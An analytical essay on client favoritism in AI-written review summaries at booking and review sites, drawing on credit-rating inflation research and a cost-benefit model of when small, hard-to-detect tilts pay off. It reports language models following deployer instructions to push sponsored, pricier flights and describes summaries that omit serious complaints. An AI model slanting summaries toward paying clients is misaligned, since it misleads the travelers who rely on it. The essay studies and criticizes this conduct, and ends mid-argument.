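# When the deployer profits from favorable AI outputs about its clients

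## Who pays, who is summarized and who relies on the summary

Travel sites, review platforms and local business directories now often place a short AI-written summary above the customer reviews of a hotel, shop or restaurant, so that people don't have to read them all. A language model, a program that learns to write from very large amounts of text, produces the summary. Many of the companies that publish these summaries earn their money from the businesses being summarized, which is a conflict of interest. Someone choosing a hotel wants to know what is wrong with it, while the hotel, which pays the company, would usually prefer that the summary not mention its faults.

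Suppose a hotel booking site lists a hotel called the Larkspur, keeps 15% of what guests pay for rooms booked through the site, and shows an AI summary of the hotel's 200 guest reviews at the top of the hotel's page. The site is the *deployer*, the company that makes an AI system available to people and decides its instructions, its sources and how its output appears. The Larkspur is a *client*, because it pays the deployer and the deployer's AI describes it. The *summarizer* is the whole system that turns reviews into a summary, including the language model, its written instructions and the rule for choosing reviews. The *reader* is the traveler who uses the summary to decide whether to book, and the reviews are the *source material*.

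The deployer is often a different company from the model's developer. OpenAI, for example, lists review summaries among the Booking.com features that run on its models. The developer may not know which hotels pay a booking site, or how much, but the deployer does, and it also writes the model's instructions.

Readers seem to give these texts weight. PhocusWire, a travel industry news site, cites a survey that asked U.S. travelers what would make them most likely to act on an AI trip recommendation. A third picked review summaries that highlight pros and cons.

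### How the money reaches the deployer

The Larkspur pays a sales commission, and Booking.com is the obvious real case. *How we work* (2025), the company's public explanation of its service, states that a property pays commission after the guest's stay. The site therefore earns nothing if a summary wins a booking that the guest later cancels, but it earns the full commission if the guest completes a disappointing stay. According to Booking.com's *Annual Report 2025*, the group offers about 4.4 million properties and derives substantially all of its revenue from travel reservation services. David Adamczyk, a Booking.com vice president, told PhocusWire that the site writes summaries for properties with at least 15 text reviews from the past three years, and that the summaries bring out both positive and negative themes.

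Booking.com also sells placement in its search results. An "Ad" badge marks a property that paid to appear in that spot. A thumbs-up badge marks a "Preferred Partner", which pays a higher commission, and *How we work* says that commission size can influence a property's place in the default ranking. The accommodation part of that page explains ranking, reviews and quality ratings at some length but does not mention AI summaries. A traveler can learn from it that money may move a hotel up the list, but not whether money can affect the text about the hotel. Adamczyk says Booking.com builds the summaries to show what is most accurate and relevant to the particular traveler.

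Yelp, the American directory of local businesses, reported that about 95% of its $1.46 billion in revenue in 2025 came from advertising, with $948 million from service businesses and $444 million from restaurants, shops and others. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an average of 509,000 paying advertising locations a month (Yelp, 2026). When it introduced AI summaries for restaurants, food businesses and nightlife, Yelp said they highlight what a business "is best known for", such as its atmosphere, service or a popular dish (quoted in *Yelp rolls out generative AI features to summarize business reviews*, 2024). Yelp has since added an assistant that answers questions about a business. *Building BAA from prototype to product* (2026), by Yelp's engineers, describes a system that chooses which sources to search, retrieves passages from reviews and other material, and has a language model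 write a short answer with citations.

Trustpilot sells subscriptions to the companies that its users review. Trustpilot's *Profitability ahead of expectations* (2026) reports revenue of $261.1 million for 2025 and 27,362 paying customers, with an average contract worth $10,852 a year. In 2025 Trustpilot also introduced an AI-generated review summary for consumers. It attributes new demand from large companies to tools that help them control their reputation in AI search results. Trustpilot states that it applies the same moderation standards to businesses whether or not they pay, but those standards determine which reviews stay on the site and don't settle how the summarizer treats them.

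Trustpilot and Yelp describe many businesses that pay them nothing, so we can ask whether paying businesses get more favorable summaries than the others. Booking.com displays only properties that have a contract with it. Every hotel on such a site is a client, so the more useful comparison is between hotels that pay the ordinary commission and hotels that pay more.

### What counts as client favoritism

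Paying hotels may get warmer summaries than non-paying hotels even without favoritism. A well-run hotel may be more likely to buy a subscription or an advertisement, and it will also have better reviews, so its summary should be warmer.

*Client favoritism* is the part of a summary's favorability that the business's being a client causes, with the source material held fixed. Favorability here means how good the text makes the business look, on whatever scale one chooses. Write S(M, 1) for the average favorability of the summaries that the summarizer produces from material M when the hotel is a client, and S(M, 0) for the average when it is not. An average is necessary because a language model can word the same reviews differently each time it runs. Then

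client favoritism = S(M, 1) − S(M, 0).

Only the payment changes between the two terms. The hotel and its reviews stay the same.

Two other things can make a summary too favorable, and readers could easily mistake either for favoritism. One is *general positivity bias*, a tendency toward favorable wording for clients and non-clients alike. The other is manipulation by the business itself, which corrupts the source material before the summarizer receives it. In the Larkspur example, 140 of the hotel's 200 genuine reviews praise the location, 90 praise the staff, 50 complain of noise at night and 12 report bedbugs. In the third case, the hotel has also bought 150 invented reviews about its quiet, clean rooms.

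| Cause | Summary while the Larkspur pays | Summary if it did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Client favoritism | "Guests love the central location and helpful staff. A few mention noise." | "Guests like the central location and helpful staff. Many complain of noise at night, and some report bedbugs." |
| General positivity bias | "Guests love the central location and helpful staff. A few mention noise." | The same text |
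| Manipulation by the hotel | "Guests love the central location, helpful staff and quiet, spotless rooms." | The same text |

A traveler who sees only the middle column cannot tell the first case from the second because the words are identical. In the third case, the summarizer handled the material it received correctly.

All three can be present at once, and a little arithmetic keeps them apart. Let V(R) be the impression that a person would get from reading all the genuine reviews, and V(M) the impression from reading everything the summarizer received, fake reviews included. The total gap between the summary and the truth as guests reported it is then

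S(M, 1) − V(R) = [S(M, 1) − S(M, 0)] + [S(M, 0) − V(M)] + [V(M) − V(R)].

The first bracket is client favoritism, the second is general positivity bias and the third is manipulation. Suppose the genuine reviews would leave an impression of 6.0 out of 10, the padded set 6.5, the summary without payment 7.1 and the summary with payment 7.4. The reader's impression is then 1.4 points too favorable, and only 0.3 of that is favoritism. Someone who blamed the whole gap on the commission would overstate its effect by a factor of more than four.

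There is evidence for both of the other causes. According to Holtz's *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (2026), Quan and Shen found that AI summaries for a sample of 905 Tripadvisor hotels were more positive than the underlying reviews. As for manipulation, AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition regulator accused one man of supplying about 100 businesses with fake review services, including AI-generated reviews.

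The closest evidence of favoritism concerns recommendations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, instructed 23 language models to prioritize airlines that paid the deployer a commission, and 18 of them recommended, more than half the time, a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price. Choosing a flight is a different task from condensing reviews, so the result makes favoritism in summaries plausible but doesn't measure it.

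The definition is narrow and excludes some cases that look like favoritism. A booking site might tell its model to be upbeat about every hotel because upbeat summaries sell rooms. The motive is commercial and readers are worse off, but if the model would treat a non-paying hotel the same way, this is general positivity bias. Something similar may apply to a summary that focuses on what a business is best known for. If that focus leaves out complaints, it could do so for advertisers and non-advertisers alike.

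Trustpilot is a more awkward case. Italy's competition regulator fined it €4 million in March 2026, and Reuters' *Italy fines review platform Trustpilot $4.6 million for misleading consumers; shares slip* (2026) reports the regulator's finding that Trustpilot's review collection services let businesses handpick which consumers were invited to write a review. If a deployer offered a service like this only to subscribers, paying would improve a business's summary even though the summarizer treated every set of reviews alike. Favoritism measured with the source material held fixed would be zero. That seems to me a real drawback of the definition, but a tolerable one, because the deployer would have to fix the problem by changing how it collects reviews, and no change to the summarizer would help.

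### Why a summary is a harder case than a labeled advertisement

When the Larkspur buys a spot in the search results and the site marks it "Ad", travelers know the hotel is behind the message and can discount it. They have less reason to discount the sentence "Guests love the helpful staff", because it reports what past guests said, and those guests had nothing to gain from praising the hotel. If the commission has shaped the sentence, travelers are trusting it as the view of past guests even though the hotel paid for it. *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which positively slanted summaries raised travelers' expectations before the trip.

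Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they give the reader no claim to check against the reviews. Every summary also has to leave out nearly everything. Juanjo Rodriguez of Lighthouse, a market intelligence company, told PhocusWire that a review summary is too short for nuance. If the Larkspur's two-sentence summary doesn't mention bedbugs, the reader can't tell whether the hotel has none, whether the summarizer dropped 12 reports out of 200 as too rare, or whether it dropped them because the hotel pays.

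In *The hidden dangers behind Tripadvisor's AI hotel summaries*, an investigation for the British consumer organization Which?, Pasola found 102 mentions of food poisoning in the reviews of a resort whose cleanliness Tripadvisor's AI summarized as "spotless". Tripadvisor replied that its summaries reflect the most common themes, so serious but relatively rare problems may not appear. Pasola did not compare hotels that pay Tripadvisor with hotels that don't, so the case is evidence only that the summary left out serious complaints.

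Deployers can answer that the reviews are still available. Tripadvisor points out that its summaries include supporting quotes and link to the underlying reviews, and Yelp's assistant gives citations. This helps with invented or exaggerated claims but much less with omissions, because citations only support what the summary includes. To find what was left out, the reader would have to go through the reviews, which is the work the summary is meant to save. Booking.com promised key insights "without the need to browse through numerous reviews" when it announced its own feature in *Booking.com Enhances Travel Planning with New AI-Powered Features for Easier, Smarter Decisions* (2024). Tailoring summaries to each traveler, as Booking.com does, adds another difficulty, because two people's summaries may differ for reasons unrelated to payment.

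### The nearest precedent

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are the closest precedent that economists have studied well. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the borrower pays the agency for the grade, and investors rely on that grade much as the traveler relies on the booking site's summary. Researchers can study rating inflation (ratings systematically better than the risk of default justifies) using decades of ratings and defaults, and they can learn from several rounds of reform.

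The parallel is weaker in two places. First, borrowers eventually repay or default, so a researcher can check a large set of ratings against what happened. No comparable event proves a hotel summary wrong, since a guest who sleeps badly at the Larkspur may have done so for reasons unrelated to the hotel. Second, analysts at an agency deliberate over individual ratings, while a large booking site can produce millions of summaries from one set of instructions. A change to those instructions can tilt every summary by an amount that nobody would notice in any single one. Automation also gives investigators a test that researchers studying ratings never had, because the site can rerun its summarizer on the same 200 reviews without the payment.

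## How paying clients inflated credit ratings

The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades bonds from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and so on down to default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades further, and each step is called a *notch*. The most important dividing line is just below BBB−. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and many pension funds are not allowed to hold anything lower, as Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*. Regulators also use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against its bonds. A borrower with a better rating therefore pays less interest, and a borrower close to the line can gain a great deal from a single notch.

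Investors paid for credit ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the borrower, or *issuer*, instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, in 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's didn't change its fee model that year, so its ratings serve as a benchmark for anything else that was affecting bonds or the economy at the time.

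Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974. The increase appeared only in bonds that were expected to bring the agency higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

This shows that S&P's ratings went up when issuers began to pay, but not that the new ratings were too high. An issuer that pays an agency may also tell the agency more about its finances, so some of the higher ratings could have been better informed. Testing whether the ratings were too high requires looking at what happened to the debts afterward.

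### How a pool of risky loans could earn an AAA rating

During the financial crisis, in 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured securities, which are claims on pools of loans. Nearly a third of these securities had been rated AAA, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010).

Much of the research concerns one kind of structured security, the *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO). A bank gathers a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on it in slices called *tranches*. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, and the top tranche loses money only after all the tranches below it have been wiped out.

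In a hypothetical pool of 100 loans of $1 million each, every loan has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying back nothing. Investors in the top tranche are owed $70 million, so they lose money only if more than 30 loans default. If the loans default independently, the number of defaults will almost always stay below 20, and more than 30 is practically impossible. If the loans all depend on the same thing, such as house prices, and default together, the top tranche has a 10% chance of losing everything. Its safety therefore depends heavily on how closely defaults are correlated, and analysts have to make an assumption about that.

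Issuers want the AAA tranche to be large because AAA investors accept the lowest interest rates. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that this tranche made up 70% to 85% of a typical structured deal. S&P's model limited its share. The model simulated the pool's losses and found the level that losses should exceed only as often as AAA corporate bonds default. A tranche qualified for AAA if it could survive losses at that level.

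### Adjustments beyond the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs rated by S&P. They defined the adjustment for each CDO as the AAA share that S&P approved minus the AAA share that its main model allowed. If the model allowed 55% and S&P approved 70%, the adjustment was 15 percentage points. Analysts can have good reasons to depart from a model, so an adjustment alone isn't a sign of inflation.

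S&P frequently adjusted the amount of AAA upward, and these adjustments grew between 2004 and 2007. Griffin and Tang looked for legitimate reasons, but neither the quality of the CDO's manager nor the cushion of extra interest that some pools earned explained the adjustments. Analysts tended to add more AAA when the model allowed less.

CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, so the model's AAA figures seem to have been more accurate than the analysts' adjusted ones. Competent analysts who were only correcting the model's errors would also have added the most AAA to the deals for which it calculated the least, since some of those figures would have been too low. But the deals they adjusted should then have held up as well as the others.

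Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only S&P's own default standard for AA. This shortfall was unrelated to judgments about individual deals. After accounting for both the shortfall and the adjustments, they found that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating, eight notches lower.

Every issuer in the study paid S&P, so there are no unpaid ratings to compare with theirs. A booking site that lists only paying hotels would have the same problem with its summaries. Some of the inflation could have come from excessive optimism about all CDOs rather than from fees. Linking the inflation to money requires comparing people or clients with different amounts at stake.

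### Two departments using one model

At S&P, the department that rated new CDOs dealt with the banks selling them and had to bring in business. A separate surveillance department monitored each CDO after the sale and had no deal to win. Both departments used the same model, but each worked out its own inputs. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the two departments' inputs for 355 CDOs on which the surveillance department had reported within 180 days of the initial rating.

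The surveillance department was more pessimistic. S&P measured correlation by how much more widely a pool's losses would vary than if its loans defaulted independently, and the surveillance department's estimate was 14.9% higher on average. It also rated the pool's average quality at least one notch lower in 36.8% of the CDOs and at least one notch higher in only 9.9%. When Griffin and Tang applied the surveillance department's figures to S&P's test for AAA, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed. S&P had not downgraded those tranches by the date of the surveillance report.

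Later downgrades were worse when the surveillance department's correlation estimate exceeded the rating department's by a wider margin. Griffin and Tang report that a gap of one unit on S&P's measure doubled the odds of a deeper downgrade. The average gap was only 0.116 units, which by the same estimate raises the odds by about 9%. Disagreement about the quality of the pool did not predict downgrades once Griffin and Tang accounted for correlation.

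The two departments' results may have differed partly because they worked at different times, and banks often finished buying a pool's loans after the initial rating. But the differences also appeared in pools that were complete or nearly complete from the start, and they were large even before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. Griffin and Tang doubt that the surveillance analysts were simply better at the job, since the common perception was that the rating department had more staff and higher pay. It is harder to rule out that analysts who regularly hear a bank's arguments come to believe them sincerely.

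### Shopping and catering

An issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to another, which can raise ratings in two ways. In *rating shopping*, an issuer seeks several ratings and publishes only the best. This can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make ordinary errors and would rate the same bond A, BBB and BB, investors see only the A. In *rating catering*, an agency rates more leniently to win or keep an issuer's business. Disclosing every rating an issuer requested, as American lawmakers proposed after the crisis, would expose shopping but do much less about catering, because the inflated rating is the only one the agency ever gives.

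Griffin, Nickerson and Tang tested the two explanations against each other in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013). If agencies keep to their standards and issuers shop, a CDO tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than one rated AAA by only one of them, because it has met both agencies' standards. Across 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches with both ratings instead defaulted more often, even though investors had paid a premium for the second rating.

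They then collected Moody's and S&P's model inputs for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the two agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57.2%. Yet the AAA tranches they approved were usually the same size, and the agencies' adjustments to their model results help explain why. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P approved about 7% more than its own model allowed. When S&P's assumptions about the pool were 10% more generous than Moody's, Moody's approved 3.5% more than its model allowed. The agency that had initially judged a pool riskier later downgraded the deal further than its competitor did.

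Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, described the pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American investigation of the crisis. Griffin and colleagues quote him as saying that he was able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal while he ran the team for one class of CDOs. The banker brought in a different agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

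Some issuers probably shopped for ratings as well. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as expected if issuers shopped, although the result for CDOs was the reverse. However, more than 80% of the tranches they studied had two or three ratings, and Griffin and colleagues point out that the data end before many of the downgrades. Shopping and catering are also hard to separate completely, because an agency has a reason to cater to issuers only if they can shop.

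If the threat of losing business inflates ratings, more competition might make them worse. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying corporate bond ratings as Fitch, the third large agency, grew. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. As its share of an industry increased, S&P's and Moody's ratings there went up and became less closely related to the interest that investors demanded. The ratings also predicted default less well. In one of their estimates, where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation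 when it expects less profit from future business.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute that Fitch's growth raised credit ratings. An industry's features can both attract Fitch and affect ratings. After accounting for such differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels. The harm from competition is therefore less certain than the inflation of CDO ratings.

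### Clients that brought in more money

All issuers pay for their ratings under the issuer-pays model, but some bring in much more money than others. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, a commentary on this research, compares types of debt. Structured securities were Moody's largest source of rating revenue from 2000 to 2008, and they defaulted unusually often at every grade. Public bodies' bonds brought in the least revenue and defaulted much less often. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two kinds of debt differ in many ways besides the fees.

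Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, examined whether an issuer gets better ratings from the agency to which it gives more work. They compared agencies dealing with the same issuer, measuring how much structured debt the issuer gave each agency to rate in the 12 months around a deal. Between 1999 and 2011, for instance, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more of this business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount.

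Ratings were more favorable when the agency and the issuer shared more business, even after accounting for late payments on the underlying loans, bond insurance and other signs of risk. The extra interest that investors usually demand for ratings like each deal's averaged 10 basis points, or 0.1 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in shared business lowered this figure by 41%, or about 4 basis points. The advantage was larger for complex deals, where leniency is harder to detect, and during the credit boom of 2004 to 2006.

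Causation could run partly in the other direction, because an issuer that likes an agency's ratings has a reason to send it more deals. But S&P did give commercial staff a role in discussing its rating criteria. Efing and Hau cite a 2004 memorandum that assigned this role to "Client Value Managers," the employees responsible for the commercial relationship with clients. The US Justice Department later used the memorandum in a lawsuit.

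### What defaults reveal about paying clients

The best test of whether better-paying clients deserved their ratings comes from India. Rules introduced there in 2010 required agencies, including the local subsidiaries of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, to disclose their financial ties with the issuers they rated. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to identify issuers that also bought other services from an agency, such as advice on managing risk or restructuring debt. Because many issuers had ratings from several agencies, they could compare different agencies' ratings of the same issuer in the same year.

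An agency that sold an issuer other services rated it 0.3 notches higher, on average, than agencies that did not. The difference was larger when the issuer paid the agency more, and it was especially large near important cutoffs such as BBB−. Agencies give ratings in whole notches, so an average of 0.3 could mean that three clients in ten received one extra notch and the other seven received none, which nobody could detect from a single rating.

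The quality of an agency's clients can't explain why two agencies rated the same company differently in the same year, even if well-run companies buy more advice. But an agency could reply that, while advising the company, it learned something reassuring that the other agencies didn't know. Becker and Baghai consider this possibility in a shorter account of the study and use defaults to test it.

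Suppose that 2% of BB-rated companies normally default within a year. If paying clients really are safer than other companies and the agency rates them correctly, more of them will get higher grades. Those rated BB should still default at a rate of 2%, because the rating already accounts for their quality. If the agency instead gives companies that belong in B a BB rating because they pay, more than 2% of its BB-rated clients will default.

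| Explanation | Rating compared with another agency's rating of the same company | Defaults compared with non-clients in the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| Clients are better companies | Same | Same |
| The agency learns good news while advising clients | Higher | Same |
| The agency is lenient toward clients | Higher | More |

Baghai and Becker found that clients in each broad rating category defaulted more often than other companies, and that the difference grew with the amount the clients paid. If the clients had been safer than their ratings implied, they would have defaulted less often than the others.

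Companies in trouble may be more likely both to buy advice on restructuring their debts and to default. This could explain the defaults, but it makes the ratings look worse, because the agency giving the advice was in a good position to know about the trouble and still rated the company higher than competing agencies did.

Rating agencies in India and the United States keep other services in separate subsidiaries, but this separation did not eliminate the difference. The separation can also be less complete than it appears. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, described a service in which an agency tells a company how a merger or other plan would affect its rating. The analysts who did this work also produced the ratings. Fitch's chief executive said in 2001 that his company had considered such a service and had seen the potential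 conflicts of interest, but Fitch began offering one in 2002.

The Indian result may not hold everywhere to the same degree. Baghai and Becker mention a study of a small sample of American bonds that found no statistical relation between fees and ratings, although its estimates were imprecise. They also suspect their own estimate is too low, because agencies may have become more careful once they had to disclose their ties to clients.

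This study comes the closest of these to measuring client favoritism as defined for summaries, because it compares two ratings of the same company made under different payment arrangements. The match is imperfect because the ratings also come from different agencies.

### What the agencies' defense can explain

Deven Sharma, then S&P's president, told the US Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse. He also said there was no evidence of misconduct by S&P's analysts and that the SEC had found no sign of S&P lowering its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang, who quote this testimony in the 2009 draft of their CDO study, concede that an SEC review of more than two million emails found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. The agencies admit they assumed too little correlation but say they took their assumptions from historical data.

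Much of this is credible. Benmelech and Dlugosz name overreliance on statistical models as one of the main causes of the failure, because the models did not allow for an economy-wide shock that would make many borrowers default together. CDOs were also built very similarly, so one model error affected many of them. Barnett-Hart's Harvard thesis, *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), examines 735 CDOs and attributes their losses primarily to low-quality housing debt from 2006 and 2007. Luo and Tang estimate that a better model of how defaults cluster would have reduced AAA-rated CDO debt by 12% on average.

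An honest error of this kind inflates ratings for every issuer, so it resembles general positivity bias in a summarizer. Clients can also exploit it. The bankers who designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software and could often tell what rating a deal would get before they asked for one, so they could fill a pool with whatever risks the model underestimated. This is closer to manipulation by the client than to favoritism by the agency, and it could inflate ratings even at an agency that favored nobody.

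The housing collapse explains why so many AAA tranches failed at the same time, but not why S&P's analysts added the most AAA where their own model allowed the least, or why most AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the AA standard. In both cases S&P departed from its own model or criteria when it issued the rating, so a bad forecast inside the model can't be the cause. The collapse also doesn't easily explain why the two S&P departments already disagreed before the market turned, or why issuers got better ratings from the agency they gave more business. Nor does it explain the ratings of corporate bonds in 1974 or of Indian companies after 2010, which had nothing to do with American mortgages.

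The agencies have a stronger defense on intent, because none of these studies can show what an analyst was thinking. The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that business relationships had influenced its ratings. S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015, but a settlement is not a court finding that anyone meant to deceive investors. Ratings can become inflated without any intent to deceive. If an agency gains business when its analysts are generous and loses it when they are strict, its standards can slip one deal at a time while every analyst believes each decision was reasonable.

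## When favoring a client is profitable despite the risk of exposure

Rating agencies have long argued that inflating ratings would lose them business. Borrowers pay for a rating because investors trust it, so if investors caught an agency favoring its clients, they would stop trusting its ratings and the clients would soon leave. By the same reasoning, a booking site has reason not to hide complaints about its best-paying hotels, since travelers who found out could book elsewhere.

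Cole and Cooley defend this argument in *Rating Agencies* with a model in which issuers pay for ratings but the agency's reputation still keeps its assessments sound. Their model retains one distortion, because issuers don't have to disclose the ratings they buy.

In Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet's model (*Rating the raters*, 2009), reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, an agency with a good enough reputation is certain to inflate their ratings. A good reputation makes false ratings believable, so an agency can build its reputation by rating honestly and then profit from inflated ratings.

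### When an agency chooses to inflate

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modeled the agency's decision as a game between an issuer, an agency and a group of investors. The issuer's investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one sometimes does. Sophisticated investors understand that the agency may have a reason to lie. Trusting investors take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay barely depends on the results. The game has five moves:

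1. The agency announces its fee.
2. The agency tests the investment, imperfectly, and offers the issuer a rating of "good" or "bad".
3. The issuer either buys the rating and publishes it or refuses it and pays nothing, and then sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors see the price and any published rating, and decide how much to buy.
5. The investment pays out or defaults. If it defaults and the agency had called it good against the result of its own test, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on.

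No issuer buys a "bad" rating, so the agency earns its fee only when it offers a "good" one. In a 2009 draft, Bolton and colleagues show that it always does so if

fee > e × d × ρ,

where e is the probability that the test is right, d is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the future profit that the agency loses if investors catch it. If the fee is lower than this, the agency reports honestly.

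Suppose the test is right 90% of the time and half of all bad investments default. A lie then has a 45% chance of being exposed. If the agency's future profits are worth $6,000, lying costs it $2,700 on average.

Without a rating, the issuer can sell one unit to each of 100 investors for $75, or $7,500 in total. With a "good" rating, trusting investors buy two units each at $95, while sophisticated investors, who know the agency would call anything good, buy none. If 50 of the investors are trusting, the issuer takes in $9,500. The rating is worth $2,000 to the issuer, too little to make lying worthwhile for the agency. If 60 are trusting, the issuer takes in $11,400 and will pay up to $3,900 for the rating, so the agency lies.

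Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more ratings inflation in boom times, when investors check less and defaults are rare. In a two-period version of the game, they found that the agency inflates ratings in the first period if it values later profits less than current ones. More accurate analysis doesn't clearly reduce inflation, because it makes a "good" rating more valuable to trusting investors but also makes a lie more likely to be exposed.

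### How honest ratings can still mislead

Rating shopping can bias ratings upward even when every agency is honest, but issuers could shop for decades before the financial crisis. In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp tried to explain why the bias appeared only shortly before the crisis. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, the issuer can shop among the agencies for the most favorable forecast, and investors don't allow for this selection. They argue that the bias appeared because assets became more complex. An issuer gains little by shopping when honest agencies largely agree, as they do about a simple bond, and gains more when an asset's complexity makes their forecasts differ.

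Suppose three agencies keep their standards unchanged but make independent errors that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.2 notches, the highest of the three ratings will be about 0.17 notches too high on average. If the standard deviation is a full notch, the highest will be about 0.85 notches too high.

Summaries can be skewed in the same way. A hotel that appears on three booking sites could quote the most flattering of their summaries on its own website. A single site could generate five summaries of each hotel and display the one that wins the most bookings. All five might be reasonable readings of the reviews, but the displayed summaries would tend to be too favorable, especially for hotels with mixed reviews, where reasonable summaries differ most. This would be client favoritism if the site did it only for hotels that pay more, and general positivity bias if it did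 it for every hotel.

### The deployer's trade-off

A deployer that considers favoring its clients faces much the same choice as the agency in Bolton and colleagues' game. Let G be the extra profit that favoritism brings in a year, p the probability that this year's favoritism comes to light, and L the loss if it does, including departing readers, fines and lawsuits. Favoritism is profitable if

G > p × L.

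Suppose a booking site could earn an extra $5 million a year by favoring hotels that pay a higher commission, and exposure would cost it $200 million. Favoritism is profitable if the probability of exposure is below 2.5% (5/200). At 1%, the expected loss is $2 million, so the site comes out $3 million ahead. At 5%, the expected loss is $10 million, so favoritism would lose money.

A deployer can reduce p by tilting its summaries less. In the invented figures below, exposure always costs $200 million, and the tilt is the average change in a summary's favorability on a ten-point scale.

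| Tilt | Yearly gain (G) | Probability of exposure (p) | Expected loss (p × L) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | $15 million | 20% | $40 million | −$25 million |
| 0.3 points | $5 million | 1% | $2 million | +$3 million |
| 0.1 points | $1.7 million | 0.1% | $0.2 million | +$1.5 million |

The site would lose money on the large tilt and make money on either of the small ones. Whenever p falls faster than G as the tilt shrinks, fear of exposure deters blatant favoritism but not mild favoritism.

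The gain also depends on how many readers trust the summaries. If the 0.3-point tilt would bring in $10 million when every reader trusts them, it brings in $5 million when half do and $8 million when 80% do. In the last case, favoritism is profitable if the probability of exposure is below 4%. Readers who trust a summary are also less likely to compare it with the reviews, so the probability of exposure may fall as the gain rises.

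L is hard to estimate, and a fine may be only a small part of it. Italy fined Trustpilot about $4.6 million. If exposure cost the booking site no more than that, favoritism that earned it $5 million a year would be profitable even if exposure were certain. Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from the loss of readers, who will leave only if they have an alternative.

The inequality describes only the financial incentive. Some companies would refuse to mislead their readers even if they were sure to get away with it.

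### How an AI deployer differs from a rating agency

A booking site can tilt every summary with one line of instructions, so it can profit even if it gains little from each hotel. If 250,000 hotels pay extra, a gain of $20 per hotel per year comes to $5 million a year. But the site also takes a larger risk, because anyone who leaks that line exposes the favoritism toward all of those hotels. Researchers who compare thousands of summaries may also detect an average difference that is too small to notice in any one of them.

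Favoritism can also arise without any employee acting dishonestly. Suppose an engineer tests two versions of the instructions on different groups of travelers and keeps the one that earns more commission. One version happens to favor hotels that pay 20% slightly over hotels that pay 15%. That version can earn more from the same number of bookings, because more travelers choose the hotels that pay 20%. The engineer may never find out why it earned more. Since no email ordered anyone to favor a client and no colleague has wrongdoing to reveal, p will be lower than if a manager had asked for the favoritism.

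Hotel summaries have nothing like a default record, and this weakens the deterrent most. Bolton and colleagues assume that a default always reveals whether the agency lied, which they acknowledge is somewhat extreme even for credit ratings. A guest who finds bedbugs at the Larkspur learns that the summary left something out, but not that money was the reason. If nothing could reveal a lie, the right-hand side of their condition would be zero and any fee would make inflation profitable. For a deployer, exposure has to come from a leak, a lawsuit, a regulator or an outside test.

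### Readers who leave without discovering the favoritism

So far we have assumed that the deployer loses nothing unless someone exposes it, which may be too pessimistic. A traveler who chooses the Larkspur because of a flattering summary and then sleeps badly may use a different site next time, even without suspecting that the hotel's commission influenced the summary.

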